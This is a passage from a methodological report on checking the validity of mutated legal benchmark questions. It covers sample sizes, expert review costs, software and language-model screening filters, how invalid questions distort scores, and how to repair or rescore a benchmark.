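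Planted defects that a person invents may be more obvious than those a language model introduces by accident, which would make the reviewers look better than they are. Planting real defects from earlier rounds of review would help, although these are all defects that someone noticed. The team also needs to plant enough defects, because a reviewer who catches 21 of 30 could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 52 to 83 percent. No legal benchmark seems to have published a catch rate measured this way, so the 70 percent used here is only an illustration.

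### How many questions to check

Reviewers often read only a sample, which adds uncertainty about the rest. A common way to express it is the 95 percent Wilson interval. If p is the share of the n sampled questions that are valid, and z = 1.96, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

In the physicians' audit, 86 of 100 questions with expanded options were valid, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 77.9 to 91.5 percent. To estimate a rate near 86 percent to within about five points either way, a team needs roughly 185 questions. For three points, it needs about 515. To estimate a separate rate for each of six kinds of mutation, it needs that many questions for each kind.

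A set of questions can contain defects even if a sample from it has none. If a share q of all questions is defective, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − q)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when q is close to 3/n, so 3/n is an approximate upper limit on the defect rate with 95 percent confidence. The attorney who found no problems in 50 *CaseFacts* claims could therefore rule out a defect rate above about 6 percent, but not one of 3 or 4 percent. Lowering the limit to 1 percent takes a sample of about 300 questions with no defects.

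These calculations treat each question as independent evidence. Variants of the same original often share its defects, so 100 variants of 20 originals provide less information than 100 variants of 100 originals. With m variants per original and a correlation ρ between their verdicts, a sample of n variants has an effective size of roughly n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). If m is 5 and ρ is 0.5, a sample of 100 has an effective size of about 33. Piccioli and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by using the whole judgment, rather than each issue within it, as the unit when calculating their intervals.

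The Wilson interval also assumes that the reviewers' verdicts are right. If they caught only 70 percent of the defects in the sample of 100, the sample would contain about 20 defects instead of the 14 they found, and the validity rate would be 80 percent instead of 86. The same correction moves the interval to about 68 to 88 percent. A larger sample would narrow this interval but not correct the reviewers' mistakes.

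### Hours and fees

Sun and colleagues cite a cost of over $120,000 for GPQA, a figure still commonly used as a reference for the price of expert-made questions. That is about $268 for each of its 448 science questions, and it covers both writing and checking, including work on questions that failed the checks. Each question took roughly two hours of work: half an hour to write, half an hour for two experts to check, and an hour for three skilled people from other fields to attempt.

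Newer legal projects report a wide range of fees. Experts who validated results for *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, earned about $40 to $60 an hour, while its annotators earned $25 to $40. *KoBLEX* (2025), a Korean set of legal questions, paid each expert about $75 to revise 20 items and evaluate another 60. Zhang and colleagues paid their two experts $15 an hour. Checking the LexPilot judgments and consultations cost $360 of the $1,470 they spent on expert work. A second expert could have repeated every check for only another $360.

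Yang and colleagues valued their lawyers' time at $1,000 an hour for those from partner law firms and $125 an hour for those hired through a data company. The total was $48,500 for 242 hours, though much of the work was unpaid. These rates imply that the law firms contributed only about 21 of the hours but more than 40 percent of the value.

The time per item varies even more than the pay. In *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of practical legal tasks in China, the time includes writing the question and a reference answer. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* estimates the time needed to link the claims in three model answers to legal sources and have a lawyer review them.

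| Source | Work on one item | Time | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *KoBLEX* | Revise or evaluate a question and answer | Just under 2 minutes (estimate) | About $30 an hour |
| Zhang and colleagues | Check a judgment and two consultations | 3 minutes 20 seconds | $15 an hour |
| Yang and colleagues | Compare two pieces of legal work | 1.9 minutes (median) | $125 or $1,000 an hour (imputed) |
| Yang and colleagues | Score one piece against a list of criteria | 4.7 minutes (median) | $125 or $1,000 an hour (imputed) |
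| *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* | Link and review the claims in three answers | 30 to 60 minutes (estimate) | Not stated |
| *PLawBench* | Write and validate a question | 3 hours | Over 100 yuan (about $14) a question |

The shortest times would not allow a full review of a mutated question. In two minutes, a lawyer might read the wage-claim question and confirm the answer key, but could hardly solve it unaided, test every option, compare it with the original and record an authority. Paying by the item also rewards speed. An expert working on *SG-LegalCite* (2026), a benchmark of citations in Singapore judgments, received 10 Singapore dollars per judgment. The 25 judgments contained 725 pairs of cases and legal principles, so the fee was about 34 cents a pair.

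### A budget for a thousand mutated questions

Suppose two lawyers each spend ten minutes on every one of 1,000 mutated questions, for a total of 333 hours. Suppose also that they disagree on 12 percent of the questions, about the rate at which law students disagreed when checking pairs of Chinese criminal cases, and that a senior lawyer needs 20 minutes to settle each disagreement. That adds 40 hours. The review would then cost about $18,700 if everyone is paid $50 an hour, or about $46,700 at $125 an hour.

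The cheaper review costs about $22 per usable question if 86 percent of the questions pass, but about $42 if only 45 percent pass, as in the review of questions about amended German statutes. Improving the mutation method or having one lawyer check the original questions first could therefore save more than negotiating a lower fee. Checking the originals would take about 33 hours at the same pace if the 1,000 variants come from 200 originals.

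The second reading is the easiest part of the budget to cut, but its value depends on whether the second lawyer can catch defects the first missed. At $50 an hour, each complete reading costs about $8,300. With 100 defects and a 70 percent catch rate, the first reading removes 70, at about $120 each. An independent second reading removes another 21, at about $400 each. If neither lawyer can detect 20 of the defects, as in the earlier example, the second reading removes only about nine, at roughly $950 each. In that case, the team would probably gain more from hiring a reviewer with different expertise or spending the extra hours on the kinds of mutation that fail most often.

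## Screening by software before the lawyers read

Lawyers' time is most of the cost of a review, so it makes sense to remove the worst variants with software first. Similarity measures compare a variant's wording with the original's. Entailment models estimate whether one text follows from the other. Language-model judges answer a direct question, such as whether exactly one option is correct. The first two methods only compare the variant with its original, so they can't detect an error that both share.

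### Word overlap and embeddings

The simplest similarity measure is the Jaccard index. If A and B are the sets of different words in the two texts,

J(A, B) = (words in both) / (words in either).

The wage-claim question, without its options, contains 29 different words. Three of the variants from earlier sections score as follows.

| Variant | Word overlap | Sound? |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful rewording | 0.62 | Yes |
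| Due date becomes "early 2023" | 0.87 | No, a premise is missing |
| Filing date becomes 10 April 2025, key stays at A | 0.93 | No, the answer changed |

The faithful rewording scores lower than both defective variants, the reverse of what a reviewer would want, so any threshold low enough to accept it also accepts the defective ones.

Embedding measures are less literal. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with related content. The filter then treats the lists as vectors and measures how closely their directions match. This helps with synonyms, but two questions that differ by one decisive word still get similar lists because the rest of their content is the same.

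*LexFlip* measures how large this problem is in legal French. It takes sentences from two Quebec statutes, on car insurance and highway safety, and makes one small edit to each, such as turning "must" into "may", swapping the insurer and the insured, or multiplying an amount by ten. The 373 edited sentences have an average word overlap of 0.93 with the originals. If m is the similarity score, s the original sentence, s′ the edited one and u an unrelated one, the test calculates

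margin = (m(s, s) − m(s, s′)) / (m(s, s) − m(s, u)).

A margin of 1 means the edited sentence scores the same as an unrelated one, and a margin near 0 means the edit barely changes the score.

| Measure | Identical | Edited | Unrelated | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 |
| Language-model judge | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.370 |
| Word overlap | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 |
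| Embeddings, highest margin (LaBSE) | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.292 | 0.039 |
| Embeddings, lowest margin (a version of BERTScore) | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 0.022 |

All seven embedding-based measures ranked the identical sentence above the edited one every time, but the margin was so small that a harmless synonym could easily produce the same drop. No practical threshold would separate harmless edits from those that change the meaning. Some edits were harder to detect than others. Averaged over all 13 measures in the test, the margin was 0.333 for removing a negation, 0.069 for exchanging "and" with "or", and 0.035 for swapping the parties. In an exam question, swapping the landlord and the tenant could reverse the answer.

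Agreement with human ratings does not reveal this weakness. *LexFlip* also compares the measures with law students' ratings of simplified insurance clauses. The difference in length between the two versions correlated with the ratings at 0.64, compared with 0.48 for the best embedding or entailment measure. The students deducted points for each error, and the most common error was an omission, which shortens the text. Yet the length measure had the lowest margin, 0.011. A team choosing a filter should therefore test it on known legal changes instead of relying on its general correlation with human judgment.

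### Entailment in both directions

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. An entailment model estimates the probability of this. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, run the model in both directions and keep the lower result. For an original x and a variant x′, the score is

M(x, x′) = min(P(x entails x′), P(x′ entails x)).

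The "early 2023" variant shows why both directions matter. Wages due on 1 March 2023 were due in early 2023, so the original entails the variant, and a good model might give that entailment a probability of 0.95. The variant does not entail the original, because early 2023 includes many other dates, so the model might give 0.05. A filter that checks only the first direction would accept it, but the variant's two-way score is 0.05. Deleting a fact always creates this pattern, because everything left in the variant was already in the original.

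If a variant adds that the employee's office is on the third floor, it entails the original, but the original does not entail it, so the two-way score rejects a harmless change. For mutations that add facts, it is better to check only that the variant entails the original, which confirms that nothing has been lost.

On the Quebec sentences, the two-way score had a margin of 0.670, compared with 0.424 and 0.473 for the single directions. *LexFlip* cautions that entailment models train on many contrasts like these, such as negations, so the result may partly reflect familiarity with them. It also tested no harmless paraphrases, so it can't show how often the filter would reject a sound rewording.

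An entailment model does not apply the governing rule either. Moving the filing date from 10 to 28 February 2025 leaves the answer at A, but the score is low because neither version entails the other. A mutation meant to change the answer should also get a low score, so for these variants the software should compare only the facts that were supposed to stay the same. Because entailment compares the facts, it can't show whether a new distractor is correct.

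### Where the filter and human readers disagreed

Chen and Besenk compared their filter with human judgments on film reviews, news articles and software issue reports. A language model or a simple rule altered each text in a way that should have kept its label, such as "positive" or "bug". Crowdworkers then judged whether the label still applied.

| | People said the label still applied | People said it did not | Total |
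|---|---|---|---|
| Filter accepted | 179 | 10 | 189 |
| Filter rejected | 66 | 42 | 108 |

Before filtering, 82.5 percent of the variants had kept their label. Among those the filter accepted, the share was 94.7 percent. However, 61 percent of the variants it rejected had also kept their label, and it accepted 10 of the 52 that had not (19 percent). The paper's table swaps the names of the two kinds of error, but the precision it reports makes clear which is which.

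Losing some sound variants to the filter matters little when software can make more. Generating and checking one variant with a language model took 4.7 seconds on average, so a thousand would take about 80 minutes. But the filter tends to keep the variants closest to the original wording, which are the least useful for testing whether a model has memorised the question.

The 94.7 percent figure probably overstates how well the filter would work on legal questions. Deleting a date leaves a positive film review positive, but it may make a question about a deadline unanswerable. Chen and Besenk set the acceptance threshold at only 0.08, just below the point where the number of usable test cases fell sharply, and did not choose it for accuracy. One of their illustrations changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", with a two-way score of 0.65,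 far above the threshold. A legal team would need a stricter threshold, set on variants that lawyers have already judged. Agreement among the crowdworkers was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.50 in a version for more than two raters.

### A model filter for public-health questions

Language-model judges can look for defects that a comparison of texts would miss, including a second correct option. Harris, Grayson and colleagues (2025) at the UK Health Security Agency report the most informative test in *Healthy LLMs?*. They generated multiple-choice questions from government health guidance, each with one correct option and six distractors. Their error categories, adapted from Gema and colleagues' review of MMLU, correspond closely to the defects in mutated legal questions.

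| Category | Meaning | Nearest legal defect |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The question and options are clear, and one answer is best | None |
| Ambiguous question | It lacks context or does not make sense | Missing premise |
| Ambiguous options | They do not fit the question or lack context | Options that no longer fit the changed facts |
| Incorrect answer | The keyed option is wrong | Changed answer |
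| Multiple correct answers | The key is right, but another option is equally valid | Distractor that is also correct |

Reviewers assign the first category that applies, so a question that lacks a fact and also has two correct options counts only as ambiguous. No category covers a change of intent, because these questions have no originals.

Two experts labelled 150 questions from an early version of the generator, which made many errors. They agreed on 81 percent, with a kappa of 0.39, and a panel of the two reviewers and a third expert settled the rest. Harris and colleagues found that even experts struggled to decide how much ambiguity to allow and when a challenging distractor becomes an equally good answer. This disagreement limits how precisely a filter can be measured against the human labels.

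The filter, a Llama model from Meta, would have reduced the error rate in this set of 150 questions from about 16 to about 8 percent. It flagged 44 percent of the questions. Based on these rounded figures, about 24 questions were defective, and the filter caught roughly 17 of them but also rejected about 49 of the 126 sound ones. Harris and colleagues had accepted in advance that it would reject sound questions, because they could always generate more.

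Better instructions and a newer generating model then improved the questions more than the filter did. In the final version, the filter flagged only about 8 percent of 15,666 candidate questions. Experts checked 800 random questions from the finished benchmark and judged about 5.5 percent ambiguous or invalid (95 percent interval 4.1 to 7.3). At that rate, the full set of 8,090 questions would contain around 445 defective ones, all of which had passed the filter. In most of the invalid questions, a distractor was as good as the keyed answer, despite specific instructions to the generator to avoid this. That was also the most common defect in MMLU's Professional Law questions, so there is little reason to expect a filter of this kind to remove it from legal variants.

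### Checking for writing flaws

Some defects have more to do with how a question is written than with its subject. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses language-model judges to check questions against 19 rules from education research. For example, options should be similar in length and fit the question grammatically, numerical options should be in order, and only one answer should be best. The tool also checks for questions that appear online and for options that give away the answer.

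The validation compared the tool's judges with 8,042 human judgments. On writing flaws in AI benchmarks, the best single judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a kappa of 0.53. On university exams, its kappa was 0.33 and its raw accuracy was 86 percent. A program that always reports no flaw scored 93 percent on the same exams, because most of the questions follow most of the rules. The people who labelled the AI benchmarks were computer-science graduates, not experts in the questions' subjects, so their labels are good evidence about grammar and the order of options but weaker evidence about whether a distractor is correct.

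Command R, an open model, agreed with people fairly well on simple points such as the order of options, but less well on whether a question contained unnecessary information. Combining it with two other open models raised agreement (kappa) only from 0.376 to 0.391. Counting only the verdicts it rated 10 out of 10 for confidence raised kappa to 0.67. A team could act on confident verdicts about simple rules and leave the rest to people.

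Some rules conflict with deliberate mutations. The tool would flag every variant that uses "none of the above", so a team that wants this format should switch that rule off. Long fact patterns may also break the rule against unnecessary information, although working out which facts matter may be part of the task in a legal question.

*BenchMarker* also examined MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that added distractors written by a language model. According to the tool, the share of questions with more than one correct answer rose from 10 to 22 percent. For a question about how much an element's atomic number changes, the correct option is "zero", but the model added "does not change" as a distractor. This is the same mistake as offering both "within two years" and "fewer than 24 months".

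Asking a model to repair the flaws instead is unsafe because it often adds new ones. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues asked three models to rewrite flawed questions, given a list of each question's flaws. The share that broke at least two rules fell from 97 percent to between 64 and 68 percent, but 56 to 68 percent of the rewritten questions had a new flaw. These counts also come from the tool's own judges, so they are estimates. The paper advises against using the tool as the only check, especially without human involvement.

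### Judges that share the generator's blind spots

If a model misunderstands a rule and writes a flawed variant, a similar model may share the misunderstanding and approve the variant. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes this risk for clinical text, where a judge from the generator's model family may give high scores to errors that the family tends to miss. Harris and colleagues used Llama models as both generator and filter, which may explain some of the defects that remained, but they did not test a judge from another family.

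In *When Knowledge Changes*, Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026) used GPT-5-mini both to write some of the changes to source documents and to judge their effect. Two of the researchers labelled 100 cases, and each agreed with the judge 93 to 95 percent of the time. In seven of the eight main disagreements, the judge treated two answers as equivalent when the researchers did not, such as "late 2023" and "September 12, 2023". The "early 2023" variant loses the same kind of detail. In a separate test, the researchers asked for each verdict five times, and all five matched in 94 of 100 cases. Repeating the question can expose random variation but not a consistent mistake.

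Researchers usually choose a judge from a different model family than the generator. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini to alter programming tasks and a Qwen model from Alibaba to check the results. Three researchers then examined 100 of the altered tasks. They agreed with 97 percent of the judge's verdicts on whether the change followed the instructions, and with 86 percent of its verdicts on whether the text sounded natural. However, the team had revised the generator's instructions until the judge's compliance scores passed 85 percent, so the judge's approval rate is no longer independent evidence of quality, and the human check becomes more important.

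Models from different families also make many of the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 entailment problems, each labeled by 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. Under the previous section's adjustment for variants of one original, the nine judges counted as only 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 problems, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9 percent of the time. The whole panel scored 72.0 percent, and its best member scored 71.8 percent.

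Kohli deliberately included many problems on which people disagree and counted the most common human label as correct, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. The models are also old by late-2026 standards. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors across two types of judge. The correlation persisted with the vendors' more capable models, so a unanimous panel is not a substitute for a lawyer's review.

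Adding a reviewer from a second model family may still catch more errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7 percent of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by a strong model from another developer raised this to 56.7 percent. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strong outside model, so the gain may have come as much from that model's ability as from its being a different model. A weaker model from another family offered no advantage over the original one. The study did not test legal material.

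The judge's instructions can also matter a great deal. On the Quebec sentences, one judge's margin was 0.421 with a detailed scoring guide and 0.687 with a simpler instruction, while repeating a run changed the margin by only 0.002. Under the guide, the judge deducted points for each error, so a clause whose legal effect was reversed lost points for only one error and still averaged 6.69 out of 10. The same judge gave lower scores when a duty became a permission (4.72) than when a permission became a duty (8.02), though both change the law. For a mutated question, it is better to ask the judge whether the answer could differ than to ask for an overall score.

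### What to drop and what to sample

These results suggest a division of labour similar to the one *LexFlip* recommends, in which its measures rank clauses for human review but do not certify them.

| Result of the screening | Action |
|---|---|
| An option is missing, two options are identical, or the key names no option | Drop |
| A rewording has a low two-way entailment score | Drop and generate another |
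| A supposedly answer-changing variant has the same facts as the original | Drop |
| A judge reports a missing fact or a second correct option | Drop if replacements are cheap, otherwise send to a lawyer |
| No filter objects | Keep for expert review |

Automatic rejection is reasonable because replacing a variant rejected by mistake usually takes only a few more seconds of computing. It is less suitable when the variants come from a small set of originals that experts chose to cover particular legal issues. If the filter rejects every variant of one question, the benchmark may lose the issue that question covers, so a lawyer should look at the rejected versions.

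Screening saves more money when more of the variants are defective. Suppose a filter performs as the one for public-health questions did on its early test set, catching 72 percent of defective questions and rejecting 39 percent of sound ones. The review budget in the previous section was about $18.70 for each question the lawyers read. If 45 percent of the variants are sound, the filter raises that share to 64 percent, and the cost per sound question falls from about $42 to $29. If 86 percent are sound, the share rises to 93 percent, and the cost falls only from about $22 to $20. Nobody seems to have measured such a filter on mutated legal questions, so before relying on these savings, a team should test its own filter on a few hundred variants that lawyers have already judged.

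Lawyers still need to check the questions the filter accepts, because these may have defects that the software can't detect, even if it is run again. The filter's approval rate therefore doesn't show how many questions are valid. If the lawyers can't read every accepted question, they should read a random sample. Reading only the questions with the lowest scores would miss flawed questions that the filter scored highly, such as one where a party was swapped but the text is otherwise identical. The lawyers should answer each question before they see any filter's verdict, since "passed all checks" could influence them as much as an answer key does.

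A smaller random sample of the rejected questions is also worth reading. It shows how many sound questions the filter discards and whether it removes some kinds of mutation or areas of law more than others.

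## What invalid questions do to scores, and when to reject a set

Some defective questions will get past both the software and the lawyers. They count like any other question, so they affect every tested model's score.

### How invalid questions change a score

Suppose a share e of the questions is invalid. If a model correctly answers a share a of the valid questions and matches the key on a share c of the invalid ones, its observed score is

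s = (1 − e)a + ec.

Suppose e is 14 percent, the defect rate that physicians found in medical questions with added options. With a = 90 percent and c = 30 percent, the score is 0.86 × 0.90 + 0.14 × 0.30 = 81.6 percent. If the original questions were all sound and the model scored 90 percent on them, its score falls by 8.4 points. A researcher could easily mistake this drop for evidence that the model had memorised the originals, even though it still answers 90 percent of the valid questions correctly.

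The model fails 18.4 percent of the mutated questions. Valid questions account for 8.6 points of this (0.86 × 0.10) and invalid ones for 9.8 points (0.14 × 0.70), so about 53 percent of the failures are on invalid questions. This share grows as the model improves.

| Accuracy on valid questions | Observed score | Apparent loss | Failures that fall on invalid questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55.8% | 4.2 points | 22% |
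| 90% | 81.6% | 8.4 points | 53% |
| 98% | 88.5% | 9.5 points | 85% |

The value of c depends on the defect. A good model might match the key about half the time when two options are correct, but a model that knows the law will rarely match a key that is wrong. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some real values. It is a corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. On the questions whose wording or answer was corrected, seven models matched the original key 8 to 20 percent of the time and scored 43 to 52 percent after the corrections.

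Memorisation can raise c. Suppose a variant of the wage-claim question moves the filing date to 10 April 2025 but leaves the key at A. A model that repeats the original answer gets credit and one that uses the new date does not, so the question rewards the memorisation that mutation is supposed to expose. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a similar problem in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, where GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software.

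### Why defects collect among the failures

In the example above, a random sample of 100 questions would contain about 86 valid ones. That is a fair estimate of the whole set's validity rate, but fewer than half of the model's failures are on valid questions. A high validity rate therefore does not show that the failures are genuine.

In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), Moshood, Bolante and colleagues found the same pattern in mutated prompts that test model safety. In a stratified sample of 150 prompts, 134 (89.3 percent) kept the original intent. But the intent was kept in only 88 (28.2 percent) of the 312 cases in which a model's behaviour flipped after the mutation. It had changed in 159 cases and was unclear in 47, and the reviewers reached no consensus on the other 18.

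Careful review does not prevent this. Three experts independently reviewed each task in SWE-bench Verified before its release. OpenAI later had at least six engineers examine each of 138 tasks that one of its models often failed, and 59.4 percent had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16 percent of the full set. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated that only 5 to 10 percent of the tasks were invalid, and noted that the figure depends on how strict the assessment is.

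An answer key is most suspect when many models agree on a different answer. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, had Claude Opus 5.5 audit the answer keys and told a second reviewer to defend them. An objection stood only if the second reviewer also rejected the key. Objections stood for 60 of the 445 questions on which four leading models disagreed (13 percent), and for 59 of the 94 questions that none of the twelve models got right and on which at least eight agreed on another answer (63 percent). The audit relied on models, which often share mistakes, so clinicians still need to confirm these results.

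Before anyone interprets a drop in scores, lawyers should read both the failed questions and a random sample of the whole set. If they read only the failures, their corrections will almost always raise the score, because they will miss questions where a model matched a wrong answer key. The medical audit guarded against this by including 60 questions that all twelve models had solved. Mixing passed and failed questions without marking which are which would also help.

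Removing only the questions that one model failed would favour that model. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) reports finishing all filtering before fixing its 1,000-item test file, and removing no items later because of model performance. This strict safeguard would also rule out a useful audit of failures. A reasonable compromise is to use model results to choose which questions the lawyers read, but to remove a question only for a defect the lawyers can identify without those results.

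### Twenty ways of updating a benchmark

Sun and colleagues measured whether updating a benchmark solves the problem of memorisation, using the fidelity measure described earlier and a second measure, contamination resistance. Fidelity compares a clean model's marks on the original and updated questions. Resistance compares marks on the updated questions before and after the model has trained on the originals. If yᵢ is the mark on updated question i before that training and zᵢ is the mark afterwards,

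Resistance = 1 − (number of questions where yᵢ ≠ zᵢ) / n.

High resistance means that having seen the original questions has little effect on results on the new ones. An ideal method would score close to 1 on both measures.

To know what the models had seen, Sun and colleagues started with 14 models and kept the ten that passed three contamination tests on all five benchmarks. They then deliberately contaminated these ten. In the mild version, they trained a model once on the benchmark mixed with 20,000 other examples, and in the intensive version, they trained it three times on the benchmark alone. The table gives average MMLU results for a few of the methods.

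| Update | Fidelity | Resistance, mild | Resistance, intensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Typos | 0.927 | 0.883 | 0.854 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Six changes combined, including new distractors | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| New questions that require analysis | 0.666 | 0.970 | 0.964 |

No method did well on both fidelity and resistance. Small edits kept fidelity high but barely improved resistance. The six combined changes raised resistance by two to four points, while almost a third of the marks changed. None of the 16 methods meant to preserve a question's meaning was significantly more resistant on every benchmark than leaving the questions unchanged. The four methods that write new questions were more resistant on both benchmarks where the researchers tried them, but had low fidelity.

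Neither measure checks the answer key. If a wrong key causes a model to fail a question both before and after contamination, the question counts as perfectly resistant. This is a particular concern with the new questions because the model that wrote them also supplied their answers. Invalid questions also lower fidelity. With the values used earlier, and if a model's marks on the two versions are independent, they alone would reduce it by about nine points (0.14 × 0.66).

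In one example close to law, the original question is "At what age can you vote?" The six-change method added context about the United States, which made the original answer incorrect. A lawyer would probably notice the change of jurisdiction at once, but the fidelity score shows only that the marks differ.

The ten models had between 3 and 34 billion parameters, which is small by late-2026 standards, and larger models may memorise differently. Even so, a team should not assume that light rewording defeats memorisation, and heavier changes need more expert review.

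### How the claim sets the tolerable error rate

Whether 5 percent of invalid questions is too many depends on what the team wants to show. If two models have accuracies a₁ and a₂ on valid questions, and match the key on c₁ and c₂ of the invalid ones, the difference between their scores is

s₁ − s₂ = (1 − e)(a₁ − a₂) + e(c₁ − c₂).

The last term can't exceed e. If one model leads by more than e, it must be better on the valid questions. A smaller lead could come entirely from the invalid ones. With 14 percent invalid, two equally able models would be two points apart if one matched 44 percent of the faulty keys and the other matched 30 percent.

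This limit assumes the worst case. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues offer a less strict one in *SALUS* (2026), which presents a tool that finds errors in benchmarks for writing database queries. They reason that correcting one flawed item among N can change the gap between two models by at most 2/N. If the flaws are independent and do not consistently favour either model, a gap is credible at the 95 percent level only if it exceeds

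1.645 × 2√(eN) / N = 3.29√(e/N).

The threshold is about 5.1 points for BIRD, whose development set has 1,534 items, an estimated 37 percent of them flawed. The first-place system did not lead any of the next 20 systems by that much. The table below applies both limits to a set of 1,000 questions.

| Invalid share | Smallest credible gap, worst case | Smallest credible gap if the flaws favour neither model |
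|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 point | 1.0 points |
| 5% | 5 points | 2.3 points |
| 14% | 14 points | 3.9 points |
| 37% | 37 points | 6.3 points |

The right-hand column is too optimistic if one model has memorised more of the originals, because every outdated key then helps that model. The limited number of questions adds uncertainty on top of both limits, and the confidence intervals described earlier measure that uncertainty.

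Many published differences are smaller than these thresholds. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audits a document-image classification benchmark that has about 10.5 percent of its labels wrong. Successive versions of one leading model differ by 0.19 to 0.82 points, while each defect the audit measured changes accuracy by several points.

Errors do not always change the order of the models. When *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) rescored 16 systems on a corrected part of BIRD, their scores changed by −7 to +31 percent in relative terms, and the ranking changed significantly. But in *From Small to Large*, removing all 125 questions with upheld objections raised every model's accuracy by two to three points, and the only models to change places were two that had been tied. Zhai and colleagues' corrections raised seven models' scores on Humanity's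 Last Exam by about 8 to 12 points without reversing the order of any two. A benchmark can thus be good enough to rank models that are far apart even if its scores are badly wrong.

A claim about memorisation requires a different calculation. New defects can lower a model's score by e(a − c), which is at most ea. If 5 percent of the mutated questions are invalid, a model with 90 percent accuracy could lose at most 4.5 points to them, so a drop of 20 points would need another explanation.

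Reddy M and Karmakar reported that scores on MMLU law questions fell from 63.5 to 43.7 percent when the questions were rewritten. By the same formula, invalid questions could explain the whole fall only if they made up at least 31 percent of the rewritten questions (0.198 / 0.635), assuming the originals were sound. The sample had only about 17 law questions, so five or six invalid ones could be enough. At ten minutes a question, a lawyer could check all the law questions in under three hours.

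### Dropping, repairing and rescoring

Once the lawyers have found defects, the benchmark's owner has five main choices.

| Decision | When it makes sense | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Drop questions | A repair would change the intent, or replacements are cheap | The remaining test is easier or narrower |
| Repair and re-review | The correct key, fact or option is clear | The repair adds a new defect |
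| Rescore on the validated subset | Lawyers have approved enough questions individually | The subset differs from the full set |
| Publish bounds | The error rate is known, but not which questions are invalid | The bounds are too wide to be useful |
| Reject the set | The likely errors are as large as the claimed effect | Coverage and earlier work are lost |

Before choosing, the owner should check the scoring software, since this takes little effort and the questions may not be at fault. Xiao and Cai give a legal example in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026). LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, includes 96 SARA questions that ask for an amount of tax. Its scorer deleted decimal points, so it read an answer of $259,487.13 as 25,948,713 and marked it wrong. Correcting the scorer raised the acceptance rate by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models.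 In a case from *Auditing the Audit* (2026), the software could read only 44 percent of one model's answers and counted the rest as incorrect. That audit now requires scoring software to read at least 95 percent of answers.

If a correction changes only the key or the scorer, the team can rescore the saved answers. Xiao and Cai did this for another tax benchmark, whose reference program did not follow an instruction to enter zero when a subtraction gives a negative result. The correction changed 27 of 300 reference answers and narrowed the gap between models. If a correction changes the question's text, the saved answers no longer apply, and every model has to answer the new version. Restoring missing text would require this for some of LegalBench's other SARA questions, which quote too little of the statute. One omits the schedule of tax rates.

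Zhai and colleagues' repair procedure would suit legal questions. Two expert teams independently proposed corrections, and other experts then chose or combined them. Zhai and colleagues treated a question as beyond repair if a correction would have substantially changed what it tested. They kept 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and labelled 689 as uncertain. They also used answers from several models as supporting evidence, which may have drawn some repaired keys towards answers that models tend to give. This could explain part of the improvement in scores after the repairs.

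Repaired sets need another full review. When Zhou and colleagues checked 200 random BIRD items by hand, they found 68 errors. The benchmark's makers had meanwhile released an expert revision, which still contained 47 of them. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), an expert found 16 invalid questions that earlier revisions of two benchmarks had missed.

Rescoring on a validated subset avoids the risks of repair, but everyone has to use the same subset. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, developers have tested their models on different subsets of that benchmark's 500 tasks. GPT-5 was tested on 477 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489, while Epoch AI used 484. The effect on scores was probably small, but a benchmark's owner can avoid the problem by publishing a list of the approved questions. A study that compares variants with originals should also leave out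 the original of any rejected variant, so that the two scores cover matching questions.

### Publishing bounds

Bounds are useful when lawyers have read only a sample, so the owner knows roughly how many questions are invalid but not which ones. Rearranging the score formula gives the accuracy on valid questions:

a = (s − ec) / (1 − e).

If a model scores 81.6 percent on a set with 14 percent invalid questions, its score on the valid questions depends on c, the share of invalid questions marked correct. That score is 94.9 percent if c is 0 and 78.6 percent if c is 1. If the lawyers' sample suggests that c is between 20 and 50 percent, the range narrows to 86.7 to 91.6 percent. With only 3 percent invalid, the range is at most about three points wide.

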